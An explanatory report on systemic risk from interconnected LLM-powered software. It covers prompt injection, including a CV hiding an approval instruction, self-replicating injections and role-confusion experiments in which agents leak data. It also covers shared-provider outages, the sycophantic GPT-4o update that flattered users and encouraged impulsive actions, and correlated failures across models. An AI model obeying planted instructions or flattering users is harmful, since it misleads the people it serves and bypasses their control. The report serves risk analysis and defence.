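# Systemic risk from interconnected software built on large language models

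## What is LLM-powered software, and when is its risk systemic?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people know LLMs as chatbots, but much ordinary software now calls one in the background. LLM-powered software is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. If it also chooses and takes actions through tools, such as sending email or editing files, it is an agent. Many of these programs do not run a model themselves but send their text to a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs a model and sells access to it.

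These programs often read each other's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example in which a human resources agent processing a new hire has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. If one agent makes a mistake, the next can build on it. And if all of them depend on the same model, a fault in that model can affect them all at once.

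The example here is an imaginary firm that sells office furniture. Its email assistant reads incoming mail, drafts replies and leaves notes for colleagues. A database assistant updates the customer records, partly from those notes, and files a ticket when the firm's software needs changing. A coding agent works through the tickets. It publishes some of its code in a package registry, a public catalogue of ready-made code that programmers anywhere can download, and reads the descriptions of other people's packages there. When a package changes, the registry emails a notice to its users, and the email assistant reads that too.

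### One stream of text

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant builds one long text from its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, the conversation so far, the emails and anything its tools have returned, such as a customer's record. It sends this text to the model, which predicts the next token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

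OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp, works this way. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes its central module, which gathers the chat history, the permitted tools and the skills (installable add-ons that give an agent instructions or tools for a task) and then calls the model. All of this goes into a single context window, the text the model can take into account at once. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that every token in that window, whatever its source, influences what the model generates next.

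Now suppose that one of the morning's emails is from a supplier and asks the reader to write all dates with the day first. The supplier means this for whoever handles its invoices, but the model may apply it to everything the assistant writes from then on. This is a very mild prompt injection, which is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for malicious text and compares it to phishing emails. But the mechanism is the same whether or not anyone meant harm, and harmless instructions can also spread.

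Mixing commands with content is an old mistake. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in the mid-twentieth-century telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Moving the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it in a similar way, by writing queries so that the database engine never interprets user input as a command.

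No equivalent fix exists for language models. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a boundary between them can be enforced, whereas a model only predicts the next token and has no such boundary. In his example, a recruiter uses a program to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. He concludes that it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely, and that designers should instead limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

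Developers try to draw the boundary by wrapping each part of the text in tags that mark its role as system, user, the model's own reasoning, or tool output, which includes web pages and emails. They then train the model to rank the roles. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. It reports that extra training on conflicts between these roles raised a small model's score on one test of developer–user conflicts from 0.76 to 0.91. The same training made the model more resistant to instructions planted in tool output.

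The model's separation of roles is also unreliable, and there is now some evidence about why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Yet when injected text imitated a user's manner, the classifiers labelled it as user text, although its tag marked it as tool output. The model represented text that sounded like the user much as it represented text with the user's tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The models the paper names, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, and newer ones may separate the roles better. But a better-trained model still works on one stream of text and separates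 the roles only by learned habit.

This matters more when an agent has more latitude. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to go through one's email and do whatever is needed, because such a broad request makes it easier for instructions hidden in the mail to influence the agent. The furniture firm's email assistant has roughly that job.

### What the programs share

The firm's three assistants may share most of their parts with one another and with programs at thousands of other firms, even though they look like separate products.

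| Layer | What it does | In the furniture firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the assembled text into a reply | All three assistants may call the same one |
| Provider | Runs the model and sells access | One outage can stop all three |
| Access library | Ready-made code that carries text to a provider and brings back the reply | Sits inside each assistant |
| Agent framework | Assembles the text, calls the model, carries out the chosen action | Runs the email assistant and the coding agent |
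| Connection protocol | A common format for requests to tools and other agents | Links the email assistant to the customer records |
| Skills | Add-ons with instructions or tools for a task | An invoicing skill from a public marketplace |
| Data | Records, documents and packages that several programs read | Customer notes, tickets, package descriptions |

Two connection protocols come up often. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way for a program that contains a model to reach outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, is a standard way for agents to describe what they can do and hand tasks to each other.

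A firm can diversify in one layer and still depend on a single component in another. If the furniture firm moved its coding agent to another provider, all three assistants might still reach their models through the same access library. A firm that buys from several software vendors may not know which model each vendor uses.

Skills are the newest of these layers, and OpenClaw's are the best documented. According to Zhang and colleagues, anyone can publish a skill in OpenClaw's marketplace after an automated malware scan, with no mandatory review of the code. *After the Party* (2026) compared three snapshots of OpenClaw's skill registry taken between March and July 2026. The number of skills nearly doubled, while downloads stayed highly concentrated, so a small number of skills are on a large share of machines. Tens of thousands of entries showed signs of running system commands and using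 the network. The scanners flagged only about 22% to 61% of true problems.

### When is a risk systemic?

If the supplier's sentence about dates leads to one muddled reply, and the firm delivers a desk on the wrong day, the firm bears the loss because it could have checked its own assistant and didn't. A risk is systemic when a single fault can cause losses at many organisations, including some that made no mistake and never dealt with its source. A loss can be large without being systemic, for example if a firm ruins itself with a badly supervised agent but harms no one else.

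*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, offers a narrower definition. It calls a property of a group of models an emergent systemic risk if tests on single models cannot reveal it, if it arises from the way the models interact, and if it makes the group less safe, reliable or accountable. This definition does not fit this report well. It would count confusion among one firm's three assistants as systemic, but exclude a provider's outage that stops ten thousand programs that don't communicate with each other.

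Contagion and common-cause failure are the two routes to a systemic loss, and they work quite differently.

In contagion, failure spreads because one affected program affects the next. Suppose an email assistant notes in a customer's file that dates should have the day first. The firm's database assistant reads the note, treats it as the firm's policy and files a ticket. This is one hop, meaning the passage of an instruction, error or goal from one agent to another. In a second hop, a coding agent reads the ticket and changes the date format in a package that the firm publishes. The failure becomes systemic at the registry, where coding agents at other companies pick up the new version, and software that expects the month first reads 3 April as 4 March. The registry can spread the failure without containing a model, because it only has to store the text and code and pass them on.

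Any of these steps could fail because a model ignores the sentence, a person questions the ticket, or a routine test catches the change of format. The supplier's request spreads only because each assistant wrongly treats it as useful. An attacker could instead write a self-replicating injection, which also makes the model copy it into output that other models may read. Researchers have measured how far such injections spread.

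In a common-cause failure, many programs fail at once because they share a component or a weakness, even if they exchange no messages. For example, if the provider releases a new version of the model that misreads dates, the email assistant, the database assistant and the coding agent all go wrong on the same morning, and so do the programs of every other customer on that version. The registry can also cause this kind of failure. If it goes offline, coding agents everywhere lose access to its packages at the same time.

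Reid and colleagues list six ways in which groups of agents fail, including two that closely resemble these routes. "Cascading reliability failures" pass from agent to agent, and "monoculture collapse" affects agents built on similar models. A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one fault or attack affects most of them. But the analysis is limited to a single organisation that controls all of its agents. Such an organisation can at least see the whole chain and switch parts of it off, whereas nobody can do this across the furniture firm, its provider, the registry and the registry's other users.

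The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the link between the email assistant and the customer records stops the supplier's sentence from spreading but doesn't protect against a bad model update. Links also carry corrections. Bisconti and colleagues expect densely connected agents to spread errors quickly and sparsely connected agents to correct them slowly.

The two routes can also reinforce each other. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a given model has a 30% chance of adopting the supplier's sentence. If the firm's three assistants run on three models that err independently, the sentence gets past all of them with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they run on one model that either always adopts the sentence or never does, the probability is 30%. The shared weakness makes the chain about eleven times as likely to complete. Real systems fall between these extremes,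 because one model can respond differently in different contexts, and different models make correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Contagion that reaches a shared layer, such as a popular package or skill, also creates a new common cause for everyone who installs it.

### How dense are the connections in 2026?

How far contagion could go depends on the links between programs. What people have mostly counted is users.

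The best series on business use of AI comes from a fortnightly U.S. Census Bureau survey. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of U.S. businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the same survey, shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The share is much higher among large firms. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which charts the 22 October release, gives 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, averaged over six surveys. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the survey used to ask about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

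Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the measure. For November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used it. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. None of these surveys distinguishes a firm where one employee consults a chatbot from a firm with fifty agents connected to its accounts, so they are a poor guide to how connected the software is.

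Personal agents are a more relevant example because they act through their users' accounts. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal data, reports that just over 3 million people give it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million use it in some way. Those weekly figures are a few weeks older than the account total, since *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the 3 million on 1 October. Even the lower number means that millions of people's agents depend on one company's service, which clearly makes common-cause failure possible.

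Counts of OpenClaw instances differ by more than a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues cite the project's own telemetry for over 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a scan of the public internet, found 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a report of about 500,000 internet-facing instances in late March, too many to be a subset of the 40,000 in the telemetry. Scans may count duplicates and abandoned installations, while telemetry misses people who never switch it on. The project's current telemetry page doesn't resolve the disagreement, because OpenClaw leaves feature statistics off by default, attaches no identifier to an installation, and has not yet put its installation counter into production. These sources support only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of instances, possibly hundreds of thousands.

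There appears to be no public census of which agents read which other agents' text, but partial maps exist. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) charted 626 agents on a network called Pilot Protocol and found about 6.3 trust links per agent, with one agent holding 39. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for agents, where fewer than one in two thousand of the possible links existed. Even so, agents were only 2.39 steps apart on average, because a few very active accounts connected the rest. Few of the links ran both ways, and a link on Moltbook shows only that one agent engaged with another, not that it adopted what the other wrote. Neither map covers links like those in the furniture firm, which run through private mailboxes, customer records and ticket queues.

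## What happens when a component that everyone shares fails?

A common-cause failure can happen whenever many programs share a component, even if none of these links exist. Ordinary software had many such components long before language models. Security researchers have argued about the danger since at least 2003, and a faulty security update in July 2024 is a fairly good test of each side's claims.

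### The monoculture debate

The best-known warning is *CyberInsecurity*, by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). By one estimate it cites, Microsoft Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. *CyberInsecurity* uses the term "cascade failure" for this kind of contagion.

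Geer and colleagues' central point is that a spare machine protects well against random faults but not against a software flaw, because a spare running the same software has the same flaw. If two machines each break down 1% of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, but a shared flaw can take down both at once. They therefore wanted different kinds of machine, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They doubted that patching could replace this diversity. Microsoft had issued 39 patches in 2003 by mid-September, about one every six days. Many home users never installed them, and operators of critical systems held off because a patch can itself break something. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used was six months old.

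The publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Some of the remedies, such as making Microsoft offer Office on rival systems, are really competition policy, and the technical argument does not depend on them.

Critics mostly accepted that identical machines share flaws, but disputed diversity as the remedy. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet because uniform aircraft cost less to buy, operate and maintain, rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one. RedMonk (2003) argued that patching and careful configuration could reduce the risk, and that an IT department with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Bradner (2004) objected that ten unrelated operating systems would confine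 a flaw to about a tenth of an organisation's machines, but the market could supply three at most.

Schneier, one of the seven authors, later conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. He also thought that two systems are little better than one, since a network is about as secure as its weakest part and a second system gives an attacker another part to try.

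That last argument holds for attacks but not for outages. A firm with two independent providers can keep working as long as either is up, whereas an attacker needs a flaw in only one of the firm's systems. If three models each independently have a 30% chance of adopting a stray instruction, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that all three adopt it is 2.7%, but the chance that at least one does is about 66%. Using three different models would therefore make the furniture firm safer if harm requires every assistant in the chain to go wrong, but less safe if one compromised assistant is enough.

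In 2007, the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, held a workshop on the plan and reported its findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They concluded that uniformity helps against attacks that exploit badly configured machines, because experts can take great care over a single configuration, but makes things worse when the flaw is in the software itself. They advised going ahead with the uniform desktops and adding artificial diversity, meaning small random changes to how each copy of a program is laid out in memory, so that an attack designed for one copy usually only crashes another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends this combination.

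Artificial diversity turns break-ins into crashes, so it doesn't help anyone who mainly needs the system to stay up. Customers of a model provider also have no obvious equivalent, since they all send their text to the same model.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that large organisations install on their computers to watch for intruders. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for. Computers that received it began to crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it.

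CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch. The template for this type of rule had 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. When one of the new rules did need it, Falcon tried to read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it assumed the code would supply 21 values.

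CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release the rule files in stages, and even customers that had held back on upgrades could receive the faulty file if their version of Falcon dated from February 2024 or later.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The losses were large for such a small share. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage directly cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that. About a quarter of those companies suffered losses, including all six airlines, which lost about $860 million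 in total, while 130 manufacturers lost a total of $36 million.

These are rough estimates. Parametrix, which sells insurance against this kind of interruption, published them five days after the event. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, expected $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra costs. Together, these are almost two-thirds of Parametrix's total for all six airlines, so either Delta fared far worse than its rivals or the total is too low.

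Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and in many cases someone had to go to the machine and fix it by hand. CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows sensors back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The best independent measurements are from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used external scans of hospital networks, already running to detect ransomware, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of these disruptions, 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. The scans can't show whether any patient was harmed or whether staff had a workaround, and a few of the disruptions may have been ordinary faults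 that happened on the same day.

The Falcon failure supports Geer and colleagues' main point, because a spare Windows computer with Falcon on it was no use as a backup, while Macs and Linux machines kept running. But their argument was about attacks that spread from one machine to the next, and here no machine infected another. Their 50% rule also applies to the wrong layer. It caps the share of an operating system, while the component that failed was an add-on that most Windows computers didn't have. The failure did so much damage because airlines, banks and hospitals had the add-on.

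The CrowdStrike outage makes Aucsmith's airline example less convincing, but not necessarily wrong. One terrible weekend in twenty years may still cost an airline less than running two of everything, though nobody seems to have compared the costs. The outage does more to weaken the claim that standard systems are easier to patch, because the fault spread through the same mechanism that let CrowdStrike update millions of machines within minutes.

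CrowdStrike has since begun to release rule files in stages as well, starting with a small test group and widening the release only if nothing breaks. Staging creates some diversity without a second supplier, because some machines still have the old version during the rollout. However, the last group waits longer for protection against new attacks.

### Outages, and why backups overload

About a year after the CrowdStrike outage, Google Cloud failed in a similar way. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares the two, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) traces the Google failure. A program that authorises every request to Google's cloud services tried to use a value that wasn't there and crashed. The problem reached every region through a database that Google copies worldwide. The outage lasted seven hours and affected more than 70 services in over 40 regions. Later in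 2025, a timing error in the internal address system of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, caused a 15-hour outage that people noticed in more than 60 countries. No model failed in either case, but software that runs on those clouds goes down with them, whichever model it uses.

Model providers have outages of their own. OpenAI had four in four days in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). The longest of those with a published account ran from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Some users of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API (the interface through which other companies' programs call the models) got errors or slow replies. Two days later, OpenAI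 pushed an incompatible configuration update that disrupted the same three products twice, for 51 minutes and then for 34 (OpenAI, 2026). All three depended on one internal service that handles logins, among other things.

An outage that locks people out of a chatbot doesn't always stop software built on the same models. On 21 July some users couldn't sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the fault didn't directly affect the models or replies through the API. Software that was already connected could therefore keep working even if its users couldn't sign in to ChatGPT themselves. On 23 July, however, the furniture firm might have lost all three assistants at once. Its staff could have answered the email themselves if they still remembered how to update the customer records without help.

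The obvious precaution is to have a second provider. This works well for one firm but less well if every firm does it, because the backup also has to handle everyone else's traffic. Suppose three providers each carry a third of the world's requests and run at 75% of capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, demand on each rises to 112.5% of capacity. Retries make the overload worse, because a program that doesn't get a reply usually sends its request again. If it retries three times, the overloaded provider receives four requests instead of one.

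This sort of overload has prolonged several outages. When Google restarted its authorisation program, all the copies in a region started at once and overloaded the database they read from. They had no backoff, a rule that makes each copy wait, ideally for a random time, before it tries again. The overload extended the outage by hours. OpenAI's service began to recover at 11:16 a.m. on 23 July, but then the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks caused a second wave of disruption. Such defences look for sudden surges of traffic, and users returning after an outage can cause similar surges. *OpenAI: Regional identity failure disrupts ChatGPT and Codex*, an analysis by ilert, which sells incident-management software, describes another July outage that began when OpenAI lost one regional copy of its identity database. The loss reduced capacity and disrupted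 both ChatGPT and Codex.

All of these overloads happened inside a single company's systems. A competing provider's systems should also overload if the traffic diverted to them exceeds their spare capacity, but a firm can't check this in advance because it doesn't know how much spare capacity its backup provider has or how many other customers plan to use it. A contract that reserves capacity would solve the problem for that firm, but the firm would pay for computers that mostly sit idle. A backup model also has to do the same job with the same instructions, and different models tend to share some of their mistakes.

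### Faulty changes that nobody notices

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all of them.

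The update went to ChatGPT, so it mostly affected people, who can complain that a chatbot has become oddly flattering, whereas a program that uses the model can't. If the furniture firm's email assistant had run on such a model, it might have started to agree with every customer who demanded a refund, and the database assistant would have recorded each refund as normal.

A less conspicuous failure followed between early August and early September 2025, when three separate bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into replies, and the third made the system choose lower-quality wording more often than it should have. Some users had suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save computing power when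 demand was high. In its account, reproduced in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company denies ever doing this.

The bugs affected Claude models at different but overlapping times. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) collects the dates from the company's notices. One bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Another degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more frequent in the last week. A third affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added the older Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Users had begun to report poor answers in August, but these at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic admitted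 that it had taken too long to notice the problem.

CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, OpenAI began to withdraw its update after three days, and Anthropic's longest-running bug lasted about a month. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is good reason to expect less obvious failures to last longer. In an outage, a program gets an error message or no reply, so it can detect the problem at once, alert someone and switch to a backup. A slightly worse answer arrives on time and in the right format, so the program uses it.

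Checking the answers is a slow way to detect a bug, because models make mistakes even when nothing is broken. Suppose the email assistant normally gets 5% of its messages wrong and a bug raises that to 5.5%. To tell the rise from chance with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the firm would have to check about 7,600 messages. At 80 messages a day, that takes 95 days, three times as long as Anthropic's bug lasted. The provider handles far more requests and could in principle spot the change sooner, but only if it has a way to tell good answers from bad ones across everything its customers do.

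Degradation also leaves more to clean up than an outage does. Once an outage ends, the furniture firm can work through the unanswered mail. After a month of slightly worse answers, some entries in its database are wrong, and the firm can't tell which by looking at them. Other programs may have acted on those entries in the meantime, in which case the common-cause failure has turned into contagion.

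Anthropic's case also complicates the argument for diversity. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which should keep some bugs from reaching every customer. But InfoQ reports that engineers who discussed the incident saw this variety as part of the difficulty, which is also an old complaint about running two operating systems.

### Withdrawal by order

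A provider can also lose the right to offer a model that still works. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5 was the more restricted version of the same model). On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them. The news site PYMNTS attributes the controls to potential security concerns. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

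Accounts of the order's scope differ. The Brennan Center (2026) calls it a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says the administration revoked all public access because of security fears. Both could be right, since a provider that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to switch a model off for everyone.

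There is little documentation of what customers did during those 19 days. Few can have depended heavily on a model that had been public for only three days, and most could presumably go back to an older one, because the order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models. The same order would be much harder for customers to cope with if it covered a model that thousands of companies had used for a year.

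Two features of the episode would matter in that harder case. Engineers normally end an outage by repairing something, which customers can expect to take hours. Here the provider had nothing to repair, and customers had no way to know whether to wait or to rebuild their software around another model. Switching to a second American provider might also have been unsafe, even one with separate models, staff and data centres, because it was subject to the same government. PYMNTS reports that within weeks the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The arrangement has outlasted the June orders, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that in August the administration finalised a framework for such models but declined to publish it. An open-weight model that a firm runs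 on its own computers would be harder to withdraw, though the firm would have to maintain it.

### What financial authorities have found

Financial regulators have thought about this dependence longer than most, because when one bank can't make payments, it soon becomes a problem for other banks. In a 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, named reliance on outside suppliers and the concentration of those suppliers as key vulnerabilities. According to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*, the FSB was concerned that a few companies supply the specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models.

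The FSB's follow-up a year later, FSB (2025), is mostly about how little the authorities can observe. It describes their monitoring as still at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no standard way to classify uses of AI. It proposes indicators for how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a customer could switch to another supplier. The full report counts dependence on suppliers among the vulnerabilities that are particularly difficult to monitor. Ease of switching is probably the hardest of the three properties to measure. A bank may have a tested contract with a second provider, but as the arithmetic of overload shows, that is a poor guide to what happens when every bank invokes its contract at once.

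By August 2026 the FSB's emphasis had shifted towards attacks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks that frontier models pose, particularly to cybersecurity. According to the summary of the letter in FSB (2026), he asked financial institutions to ensure that they can recover from disruption and that their critical suppliers are resilient.

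Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, which has raised similar concerns. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) set out its Financial Policy Committee's views on AI, and Payment Expert's *Bank of England deep dives into AI’s financial stability risks* (2025) lists over-reliance on a small number of providers among the main worries. A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that, in a letter lawmakers published in April 2026, the Bank said it was running scenario analyses and simulations, and working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading.

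Britain has legal powers over suppliers that the financial system can't do without, but as of April 2026 it had not applied them to any company. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complaining that the powers were "sitting unused", and a Treasury minister who expected the first decisions within the year.

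Neither authority has published a figure for how much of the financial system would stop if a particular model failed. Market share would probably be a poor guide, even if the authorities had good data on it. The CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American banks an estimated $1.1 billion, although the product was on fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers.

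## Do different models fail on the same inputs?

A second provider can keep the furniture firm running when the first has an outage, but it protects the firm from wrong answers only if the two models tend to go wrong on different inputs. Engineers once assumed that programs written separately by different people would fail on different inputs, but they were wrong.

### Programs written separately

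In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the flaps on the Airbus A310.

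Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more inputs, where its answers were checked against those of a trusted 28th program. Six programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one in a thousand inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

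About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from the two universities failed on some of the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work independently.

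Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and they did not rule out N-version programming as long as nobody expects the reliability that independent failures would give. Supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded in a follow-up analysis that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of the shared faults.

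Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on each of 429 inputs out of a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many agents computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

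Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible trios of the 48 programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a few bad programs, since the worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. A trio still fails when two of its programs make the same mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the expected gain. Groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

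### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose the furniture firm has two models check every invoice, and each misses 5% of the faults. If they miss faults independently, both miss the same one 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or 0.25%. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher. For two events that each have probability p and whose correlation is ρ, the chance that both happen is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

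The first term is the answer if the two events are independent, and the second is their covariance, which measures how much they tend to happen together. With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss about 2.6% of faults, ten times as many as the firm would expect, and the second checker misses more than half of the faults that the first one misses. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of faults that both miss.

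A similar limit applies when models give numbers and the firm averages them, as it might with sales forecasts. Let each model's error have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The sum of n errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

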